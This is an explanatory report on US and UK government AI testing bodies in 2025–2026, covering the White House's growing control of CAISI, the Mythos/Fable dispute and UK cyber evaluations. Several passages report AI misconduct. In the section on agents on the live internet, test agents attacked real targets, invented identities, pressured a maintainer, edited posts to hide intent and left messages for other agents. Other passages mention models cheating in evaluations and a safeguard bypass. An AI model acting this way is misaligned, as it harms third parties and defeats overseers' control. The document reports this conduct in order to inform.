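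The group on bias continues less of the institute's earlier work than it appears to. Its full name is Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations, or BENGAL, and it works with IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. It studies misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack, so that intelligence analysts can use language models with confidence. This has little to do with unfair decisions by algorithms, such as the refusal of a loan. Misinformation had also returned to NIST's list of subjects, apparently acceptable as an intelligence problem, ten months after the White House had ordered the word removed from the agency's risk framework.

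NIST said it was "restarting" the chemical and biological group, so the group had stopped. This is surprising, because Lutnick had named both subjects among the centre's main concerns in June 2025. The centre may have continued its own tests during the gap, but outside specialists had no consortium group through which to contribute to them.

### Continuity or a change of priorities

Observers disagreed about the renaming from the start. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (quoted in MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). He pointed to the centre's focus on security flaws, model evaluation and the risks of domestic and foreign models. His group wanted Congress to give the centre more money and authority, and it was easier to ask Republicans to fund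 a body that Trump's Commerce Secretary had endorsed.

In an opinion article for Harvard's Kennedy School, Carvao (2025) saw a pivot from a vision that emphasised long-term risk and public accountability to one that put innovation, speed and global competitiveness first.

Carson was right about the testing, since the agreements with companies, the work with security agencies and the research on hijacking all continued, and the move towards national security had begun under Biden. Carvao exaggerated how far the earlier institute had served public accountability, because its consortium published no records and its tests were not binding. But he was right about the purpose of the work. The decisions that the centre should stop working on synthetic content and should lobby against foreign regulation were political. No discovery about AI required them, and they came within six months of a change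 of president.

The US institute's growing attention to Chinese models is harder to attribute to politics alone. DeepSeek released R1 in the month Trump took office, and any American government would probably have wanted to know how good it was. In Britain, Peter Kyle had already given UK AISI a similar task. A Democratic administration might well have ordered the same tests of ability and security, but it would have been less likely to frame the published results in terms of American dominance.

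## The White House takes closer control of the US centre in 2026

Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, gave CAISI its duties in 2025, and the centre was still part of his department in November 2026. But from April 2026, White House officials took a growing part in deciding who ran it, what it could publish and whether anyone acted on its findings. Official documents and named spokespeople confirm the text of the main order and the changes in the centre's leadership. Most accounts of the reasons for them come from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

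### Two directors in April

Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, started as CAISI's director on Monday 20 April and had left the post by Thursday. Unnamed people told the Washington Post that the White House had forced him out because of his time at Anthropic, as quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). MeriTalk's summary of the Post story adds that officials acted once they realised he had worked there.

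Anthropic was on bad terms with the administration. It had refused to let the armed forces use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters write that the Pentagon responded by labelling the company a "supply-chain risk", a label that stops contractors from using its AI in military work.

In the Commerce Department's version, the department itself had picked someone else while Burns was still completing his paperwork and induction. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported this version, also from anonymous sources. The Post's version is more convincing because Commerce had only just chosen Burns and had no obvious reason to change its mind within a week.

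His replacement, Chris Fall, had a background in managing government science. He had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science, spent three years as a vice-president at MITRE and then advised the deputy commerce secretary, according to Bennet (2026) in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. In 2025 the White House had told CAISI to hire leading AI researchers. Burns's removal probably also made that harder, because many people with the right skills have worked for Anthropic or might want to.

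Lutnick himself may have invited the White House to help run CAISI. An unnamed senior Commerce official told The Information, in a story that Reuters summarised in October, that Lutnick had asked two White House officials about six months earlier to manage the centre jointly with him. They were Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber security policy across the government. If this is right, the White House was helping to run the centre before any order changed the centre's position.

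### The May agreements

On 5 May the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* said that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. The centre had published detailed results for only a few of these, even before anyone told it to stop publishing.

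Developers often gave CAISI versions of their models with some or all of the safeguards removed. This let testers avoid repeated refusals and see what a model could do for a criminal who had got past its filters. The new agreements also allowed testing on classified systems, and specialists from other agencies could take part through the TRAINS taskforce. NIST had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's directions and the AI Action Plan.

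The announcement disappeared from the Commerce Department's website later that month without explanation. In June, people familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that White House officials had ordered the removal while finishing an executive order on AI. Hindustan Times reprinted the Journal's article as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. There is no sign that the companies withdrew from the agreements.

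The announcement contained no test results or technical details that an attacker could use. It was more likely removed because it presented CAISI as the government's main tester of new models, just as the White House was about to give much of that role to other agencies.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order, titled "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", on 2 June (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026). Much of it is about defending computer systems, for example by giving rural hospitals and community banks better access to cyber security tools. Its third section sets up a way for the government to examine powerful models before their developers release them.

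The order gives the main tasks to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and does not mention CAISI. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, while CISA defends civilian networks.

| Task | Lead | Role of Commerce or NIST |
|---|---|---|
| Develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities and set a threshold for a "covered frontier model" | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Consulted |
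| Decide whether a particular model passes the threshold | Director of the NSA | None stated |
| Design a voluntary framework for early access to models | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Consulted |
| Run a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates repairs | Treasury | None stated |

Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a covered frontier model. If the model counts, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The framework is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise a compulsory licence for new models.

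Only a model's cyber abilities count towards the threshold. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The new process therefore covers only part of what CAISI was already testing, which included chemical and biological risks as well as cyber attack.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that a major developer could decline to take part, that the agencies could define covered models too narrowly, and that 30 days could be too short to find the dangers. The order also came with no new money, and the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

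The agencies had until 1 August to finish the tests and the framework. They apparently did so, because the October Reuters report described the centre as having a role in the administration's framework for testing models before release. But outsiders could not judge the result. On 9 October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) described the assessments and the choice of trusted partners as internal government processes. There was still no public definition of a covered frontier model, and no criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

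### Who gained influence

The Journal described the order as a win for Cairncross and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who had both wanted model testing to focus more on security. The order gave Bessent's department the clearinghouse and a leading role in the framework. Cairncross had to be consulted on almost everything, but his office led none of the main tasks.

Some officials resented this. They thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, and they blamed Cairncross for taking over. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who had been Trump's main adviser on AI, warned that too much testing would slow companies down whichever office was in charge.

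Cairncross and Bessent also reportedly fell out with each other. Unnamed sources in Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) said that Cairncross thought the Treasury was too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross was not acting urgently enough. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston said the two men were working closely together.

OpenAI sided with CAISI, asking in a policy paper published around the time of the order for the centre to have more resources and responsibilities. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters that the centre could do sophisticated testing. The company had worked with the centre since 2024 and may have preferred a tester it knew to the NSA. Companies had reason to worry about the change, since security officials might be quicker to call a model risky and delay its release.

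A separate presidential memorandum on AI and national security, issued on 5 June, also left CAISI out. In it, Trump told the Defense and Energy Departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to help companies protect their data centres and models, working through the NSA's AI Security Center. His 2025 AI Action Plan had given CAISI a part in protecting American developers from hackers and insiders.

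### The halt to publication

The Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that by the week after the order, officials including Cairncross had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies put the order into effect. Huston did not deny this when the Journal asked, and said that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

The sources said CAISI was still evaluating models and working with other agencies. The instruction therefore changed what outsiders could learn more than it changed the staff's daily work, at least at first. The restriction was also incomplete, because the centre released its assessment of GLM-5.2, the Chinese model, in July. Officials may have made an exception for Chinese models or been worried mainly about American ones, but the record does not settle this.

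The halt continued after the reason given for it no longer applied. The order's deadlines had passed by the beginning of August, when members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). In November the AP wrote that the centre had stopped publishing its research, a broader halt than the one to model assessments that the Journal had described.

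### Mythos and Fable as a test of influence

A dispute that began ten days after Trump signed the order gives the clearest evidence of how much CAISI's findings counted. It concerned two versions of the same Anthropic model. Fable 5, which the company released to the public in early June, redirected questions about cyber security and biology to an older, weaker model. Mythos 5 lacked some of these safeguards, and Anthropic planned to offer it only to selected organisations that would use it to find and repair flaws in software. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported that about 200 companies already had access to an earlier Mythos model on these terms.

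The administration had threatened Anthropic with export controls some weeks earlier. The White House said the company had given Mythos to a foreign organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said that the organisation was a global telecoms company and that Anthropic had withdrawn its access without needing to be threatened.

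On Thursday 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, phoned Bessent. Amazon's researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards and used it to get the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. The next evening the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving either model to anyone outside the United States or to any foreign national inside it. The ban covered Anthropic's own non-citizen employees (Fortune, 2026). The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

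Accounts differ on how serious the finding was. A cyber security executive who had seen Amazon's research told Fortune that it was not aimed at attacking anyone. Anthropic said that if the government applied the same standard to every company, releases of new models would essentially stop, because nobody could make a model completely resistant to such tricks. An unnamed administration official replied that Anthropic had known its safeguards could fail and had released the model anyway.

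CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline, according to Transformer, and someone reportedly briefed Fall on its technical abilities. Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved Fable's release, though Axios does not report which office approved it. If CAISI's tests contributed to that approval, the government within days gave more weight to a company's telephone call to the Treasury Secretary.

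According to a Politico list repeated by Transformer, the officials who took part in the first discussions about Mythos included Cairncross, Bessent, Lutnick, three members of Trump's White House staff, and the Commerce official in charge of export controls, but nobody from CAISI. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and government officials the following Monday, after the controls were in place. Meanwhile Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

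By letter, Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners on 26 June and removed the remaining controls on both models on 30 June. Thomas and colleagues report that, in return, the company agreed to work with the government on procedures for these and future models and to tell it about malicious use. Anthropic had added a safeguard that blocked the behaviour Amazon had found. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises.

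CAISI may have had more influence on this second decision. Anthropic wrote that the centre's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". A favourable test of the new safeguards would have given Lutnick a technical reason to lift the controls. But if CAISI also thought well of the old safeguards, which had led Commerce to impose the controls, then the department either did not ask its own experts before it acted or overruled them.

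The centre published no report on either model, so the public learned its opinion only from a company that wanted its product back on sale. The halt to publication therefore gave outsiders less reason to trust CAISI's work in the case where an independent account would have been most useful.

Anthropic's published safety document for Mythos and Fable lists several flaws found by UK AISI but none found by CAISI, and OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 is similar. This may be another sign of the centre's weakness, though the companies may have agreed to keep CAISI's findings confidential.

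The dispute also made the order's promise of voluntary testing less credible. Trump had ruled out using the order to create a compulsory licence, but ten days later his Commerce Secretary imposed one on a single company under export law. At the administration's request, OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile and argued that it was undermining safety and governance around the world.

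### A centre without a permanent director

Fall resigned on 20 July, three months after his appointment. Benno Kass, a Commerce spokesman, confirmed the resignation to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). His colleague Kristen Eichamer said that Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, would also act as director of CAISI. Neither gave a reason. An unnamed Commerce official said that Fall's appointment had always been temporary and that Raman had spent several weeks reviewing candidates to succeed Fall.

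The official's explanation is plausible, since Commerce had needed someone at very short notice in April. There is no direct evidence that Fall left over the halt to publication or the Anthropic dispute. But the department had expected to name a permanent director within weeks, and it still had not done so in November. Raman was running the whole of NIST at the same time. Any permanent director will know that the White House forced out one director within days and excluded the next from its most important decision.

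The White House was losing experienced staff too. Sacks had given up his daily role earlier in the year, and Sriram Krishnan, the other main architect of Trump's AI policy, was due to leave at the end of June. Cairncross's head of policy also planned to go.

### "Super intelligence" and the new reporting line

In September Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026), this was Executive Order 14434. The order applies to websites, official communications and documents without the force of law. Executive Gov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* adds that agencies do not have to change existing regulations, contracts or grants.

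Guidance for the Marine Corps says that the order's term covers the same technologies as the legal definition of artificial intelligence. It does not mean AI far more capable than any human, as "superintelligence" does in most fields. By 30 September NIST had renamed its general page on the subject *Super intelligence* (2017), although the page still linked to the "AI Risk Management Framework".

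CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) by 12 October. Unlike the 2025 renaming, this one came with no public list of new duties. The Pentagon's AI office changed its name a month later and said its programmes would continue as before. "Super" in the new name is therefore not evidence that CAISSI's staff had started to study more advanced systems.

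Changes to the chain of command mattered more. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to coordinate the government's work on AI. The other three leaders run the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research and engineering, and the government's personnel office, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. None of the four comes from the Commerce Department. The force reports directly to Trump and Wiles.

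Eight days later, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Its source, an unnamed White House official, attributed the plan to poor coordination with Commerce and wanted the centre's leaders closer to decisions about AI. The three officials' names were not public, and neither the White House nor Commerce immediately responded to Reuters.

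The Associated Press published a similar story on 8 November. Two former government officials said CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. The two may have been describing the October plan or a looser version of it. They asked for anonymity because they feared reprisals against current staff. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre, but sent a general statement about the Super Intelligence Force and a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his science advisers.

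Later in November Cairncross left the government, and Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, announced that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, would succeed him. Al-Ahed News' *Pentagon Official Kirsten Davies Named New US National Cyber Director* relays an Axios report that Cairncross did not want to stay for another two years. Other unnamed officials told Axios that a senior Trump aide had pushed to remove him because he lacked cyber security qualifications. It was unclear whether CAISSI's leaders would report to Davies.

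### The money and the bills

None of these changes brought the centre more money. It still had $10 million a year from Congress, plus about $5 million for 2026 through its loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which helps agencies pay for technology projects.

Two proposals in Congress would have changed this. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee considered in the last week of June, would write the centre's duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million. Some members wanted much more, but a procedural rule stopped them from proposing more than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee. The $20 million is less than the $28 million in NIST's own plan for 2027. The bill would also require a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST.

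The other proposal, the Great American AI Act, was a discussion draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would have authorised $100 million and moved the centre out of NIST but kept it within Commerce. The centre would have licensed private auditors of AI companies, though the companies would not have had to follow the auditors' advice. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws more broadly than most Democrats would accept. Transformer reported in July that this left the draft almost no chance of passing in the current Congress, although Obernolte and Trahan were trying to pass parts of it separately.

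There is no record of either proposal becoming law by late November. Democrats won both chambers in that month's elections and will take control in January. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it. Even a successful bill might not bring the full amount, because Congress authorises spending in one law and usually provides the money in another.

Transformer's two unnamed sources said House members and staff had also discussed moving the centre to the Department of Energy, the Pentagon or the State Department. The Department of Energy has supercomputers and experience of nuclear security. One argument for moving the centre out of the Commerce Department is that the department's main purpose is economic growth, which could conflict with a finding that a profitable model is dangerous.

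### For and against central control

Some secrecy is necessary, because a full account of how a model broke into a network could help criminals do the same. UK AISI already keeps many of its own tests secret. The NSA also knows more than NIST about how foreign states attack computers, so it makes sense for the NSA to write the hardest cyber tests.

Central control could also have given the centre more influence. The Mythos dispute suggests that a small office several layers down in the Commerce Department can do good technical work and still have no say when the president's advisers decide. Officials working beside Kratsios and the National Cyber Director would at least hear about a decision in time to contribute. Some people told the AP that being closer to Trump could make the centre more prominent and perhaps bring it more money.

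But these arguments do not justify everything the White House did. In May, CAISI had published its scores for DeepSeek V4 Pro, including a comparison of cyber abilities, without telling readers how to carry out an attack. It could have kept publishing summaries like this while keeping the dangerous details secret. The hoped-for extra money had also not arrived by November, though the closer reporting line was only weeks old.

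The Federation of American Scientists objected that the director of the NSA both helps set the threshold for covered models and decides which models cross it. Nobody outside the process can catch a mistake. The federation suggested that federally funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE and MIT, should check the tests, and that NIST should publish the criteria for trusted partners. These centres already have secure buildings and do not depend on AI companies for money. The extra check would take time, and federal agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal is modest and would meet most of the security concerns.

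Secrecy may also narrow what the centre studies. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, told the AP that treating model safety as a matter of national security pushes consumer protection, privacy and civil rights aside. The centre had already dropped much of its work on such subjects before 2026, but the new arrangement makes that work less likely to return, because intelligence and defence officials have little reason to ask for it.

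Other researchers also lose useful evidence if the centre is not allowed to release its findings. Sayash Kapoor, who studies AI agent evaluation, told the AP that there is still no standard way to test how safely an agent acts. For example, a tester who checks only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake it made while booking it. CAISI had published work on this kind of problem, including cases in which models cheated in tests. University researchers can use such findings to improve their own tests.

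The risk to independence is harder to measure. No source describes the White House changing a test result, and some of the centre's evaluations of Chinese models were favourable even when Lutnick was not. But an office whose leaders report informally to the president's staff has little protection if a result embarrasses the administration or a company close to it. The White House could also end an informal arrangement, or extend it to cover what the centre tests, without telling Congress. Congress could write the centre's duties into law and require a public summary of each assessment, leaving the details classified, though a president could still choose the centre's director.

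## Britain in 2026: cyber testing, access to American models and new money

As the White House took closer control of the American centre, UK AISI was becoming known abroad for its cyber tests. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). UK AISI published its findings six days after the announcement.

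### The simulated network attack

UK AISI had long used capture-the-flag challenges, which test one hacking skill at a time. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on the expert-level ones, which no model could complete before April 2025. But a real attacker has to combine dozens of steps across several machines, so the institute had built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network. A full attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimates a person would need 20 hours.

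The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Performance was still improving at that limit, so an attacker who used more tokens might succeed more often.

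By early May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview, which the institute tested later that month, finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the rise from three successes to six could be chance. But the newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts.

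These networks were easier to attack than most real ones. They had no staff watching for intruders, they lacked common defensive software, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. The model also started with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company systems on its own, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

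Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* records one of their arguments, that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests but its launch caused no catastrophe. This is a good argument against predicting immediate disaster from a test score, but it does not contradict the institute's narrower conclusion about weak networks.

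Ministers acted within two days of the institute publishing its results. On 15 April, Liz Kendall, by then the science secretary, and Dan Jarvis, the security minister, warned companies that AI could now do work that had required rare expertise (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats*). Few of the institute's other results had given ministers such a clear and urgent message for the public.

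### How fast the models were improving

UK AISI also measures progress by how long a human expert would need to do the tasks that models can complete alone. In December 2025 it estimated that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it shortened its estimate for cyber to 4.7 months, according to Tokenfeed's *An AI just passed every cyberattack test Britain could design*. By April, ministers were using a figure of four months in their letter to businesses, DIGIT reported.

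The length of the tasks grows almost threefold in a year if it doubles every eight months, and eightfold if it doubles every four. These rates are uncertain. The institute calls the set of tasks narrow, and it later found that allowing models more computing time changed how fast they appeared to improve. In July it also reported that it had found models cheating in all its evaluations of cyber ability, so testers have to read what a model did before they can trust its score.

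AI models solved the institute's hardest test even sooner than these estimates implied. The institute's staff spent five months designing, building and securing "Zero Energy", which simulates the network of a company that produces sensitive commercial research. On 1 December the institute announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had completed it. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes the institute as saying that the test "was solved the first time we used it".

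GPT-6.2 Astra needed 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 in tokens, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*, a Turkish news report. At that price, a criminal could afford many attempts. For the first time, the institute also saw the models carry out original security research by themselves. However, Zero Energy still had no human defenders, and the institute had removed the safeguards that normally stop a model from helping with attacks. OpenAI said it had released GPT-6.2 Astra with stricter protections than the tested version had.

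### More cyber work on the blog

Cyber attack became much more prominent on the AI Security Institute's blog in 2026. Seven posts between January and October were mainly about how well models attack computer systems, compared with none in 2025. They covered Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, the simulated networks, the effect of larger computing budgets, the rate of improvement, open-weight models and Kimi K3, a Chinese model that the institute assessed jointly with CAISI.

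This count overstates the change in the work, because the institute had been running cyber tests throughout 2025 and summarised them in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The blog also gives no sign that cyber work replaced research on society. The human influence team had two posts in 2025 and two in the first ten months of 2026. The 2026 posts were about chatbots that flatter users and whether an AI identifies itself as an AI when asked.

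The models gave the institute good reason to do more cyber testing. Once a model could finish The Last Ones, that network was less useful for comparing the best models, and staff had to build harder ones. In April the institute planned simulations with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. These take longer to build than a list of questions, so cyber testing probably took up a growing share of engineers' time.

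The work also became more urgent because, according to one of the July findings, the best open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the leading closed ones in cyber ability, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Criminals can strip the safeguards from open-weight models, so the institute's results on a restricted model gave some warning of what criminals might soon be able to run themselves.

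### Agents on the live internet

In August the institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had tried to attack real people and organisations. Its staff had run seven models 122 times in all on two simulated networks, one existing and one new. They gave the agents internet access to download tools, and switched off the companies' cyber filters to see the models' full ability.

On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unauthorised actions in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

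In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also sent people malicious files. On the code-sharing site GitHub, it left messages and accounts for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them.

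The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of real harm. But it acknowledged that in several cases only people's vigilance had prevented harm.

The institute accepted some of the blame. It had given some agents faulty instructions, which implied that they had to go beyond the task's limits to solve it. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone, and it had no system for watching the test as it ran. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. These mistakes do not fully explain the agents' behaviour, because Mythos 5 sometimes behaved this way even with correct instructions.

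Mythos 5 broke the rules in nine of its 43 runs, or about a fifth, but this is a poor estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere. Some agents used what others had left behind, so the runs were not independent, and the institute could not be certain when the agents recognised that their targets were real.

Out-Law reported that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show off the developers' products. But the institute has no model to sell, and its account disclosed the institute's own errors. It told GitHub and other affected parties before publishing, and planned an independent review by METR.

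The incident changed the institute's research as well as its security. The institute now requires staff to justify internet access for each test, and it has begun adding live monitoring and checks that tasks are solvable. At the end of September it published an evaluation showing that GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without permission in simulation more often than earlier OpenAI models did. In October it published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had pursued its attack. The attack happened in a test of hacking ability, but it also concerned alignment researchers because the model had used deception without being asked to.

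Anthropic reported some progress on the same problem with its next model, Mythos 5.1. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, the company found severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of simulated runs, compared with roughly 80 per cent for Mythos 5. UK AISI was well placed to check this claim, but Anthropic did not give it access to Mythos 5.1 before release.

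### Access to American models

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only. It was the first time the company had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The company gave no reason. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) presented the decision as Anthropic's own.

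British officials feared that Anthropic's refusal was the start of a trend. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which relays a Financial Times report, says that some suspected the refusal followed an American request but had no confirmation. In August, two months after the United States temporarily barred foreigners from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the Cabinet Office had already ordered an urgent assessment of the risk of losing access to the newest models.

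The July incident may also have contributed, since Anthropic responded to it by pausing some outside cyber evaluations. But ITPro reported that the company had given Mythos 5.1 to similar American organisations, so a general pause would not explain why it left out the British institute. A complete American ban on sharing new models is unlikely at that stage, because the institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in the same month.

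On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). The companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days before the report. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose article appeared in Business Standard.

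American officials said they wanted to confirm the models were secure before sharing them with partners. One told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, whereas Bloomberg described it as a change. Both could be partly right if American agencies had always wanted to test first but had not previously asked companies to delay British access. The reported request was only for a delay, but a delay past the launch removes the main benefit of pre-deployment testing, which is the chance to fix a fault before the public can use the model.

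MPs were also having trouble getting a meeting with the institute. Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained to its director, Henry de Zoete, on 7 September that a July request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The institute then offered a date when Parliament was not sitting (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). De Zoete replied by letter later that month.

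Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, wrote that the institute regained access after 17 days, the time between the Politico report and a Telegraph report of 11 October that the White House had reversed its position. The disruption lasted 40 days if counted from the launch of Mythos 5.1, although it is not certain that the American government caused the first refusal. In October the minister for AI said that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

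| Models | Launch in 2026 | Did UK AISI test them before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | June | Yes |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | Early September | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly not |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | Yes |

The institute therefore seems to have missed four models. Mythos 5.1 was probably the greatest loss, because Anthropic promoted it as its most advanced model for biology and cyber security and restricted it to approved partners. Outside testers can usually examine a model once it is on general sale, though they cannot switch off its filters. It is unclear whether the institute ever received Mythos 5.1.

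The longer-term damage was that the institute became less confident it would receive models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argued that the institute could no longer take privileged access for granted and should develop work that depended less on it. They suggested helping British companies that test AI, setting requirements for models in critical infrastructure, and studying ways to verify what AI agents have done. The institute already has some of what it would need, including its Inspect software, which several national institutes use. But none of this would replace early access to the strongest models, and that access had made the institute's cyber results valuable to ministers.

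### New leaders and Burnham's plans abroad

De Zoete had succeeded the interim director, Adam Beaumont, in August 2026, just before the dispute over access. Beaumont was formerly the chief AI officer at GCHQ, according to the encyclopedia article *AI Security Institute*. By the end of November, de Zoete and Nate Burnikell were the two directors.

The institute published its Mythos and GPT-5.5 results under Beaumont, so the new leadership does not explain the emphasis on cyber testing. Neither does Andy Burnham's arrival as prime minister in July, though his government did change how much it used the institute in foreign policy.

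In September, Burnham went to the United Nations General Assembly in New York and proposed that the institute take a leading role in AI safety and regulation. He presented Britain as an "honest broker" between other countries and told business leaders he wanted a single set of global principles and standards. Donald Trump called the idea of worldwide AI regulation a "globalist scheme". The news that the White House was keeping models from the institute came the same week. British officials played down the news and said the two governments were working closely together.

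On 30 November, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he wanted the G20 group of large economies to agree a compact on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027. His principles included human control, transparency and independent checks on how companies develop AI. He relied on the letter in which the institute had warned him that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee it. The Straits Times reported that the institute also thought AI systems that improve themselves without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". The institute called its main conclusion highly uncertain.

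The institute has some advantages as a broker. It belongs to neither the United States nor China, and it had signed agreements on AI safety with Australia and Germany before Burnham took office. But its best evidence comes from American companies' models, and Trump opposes the kind of agreement Burnham wants to base on that evidence. If the White House asked companies to withhold models again, Burnham would lose some of that evidence as well as the institute's early warnings.

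### The budget and the security package

In the 2025 spending review, the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, pledged £240 million for the institute, according to Out-Law. That would cover a little over three and a half years of the institute's annual budget, which Mint puts at about £66 million. In May 2026 the Star gave a total of £360 million, which presumably includes money from earlier years. It cannot include the extra £120 million that ministers did not announce until October 2026.

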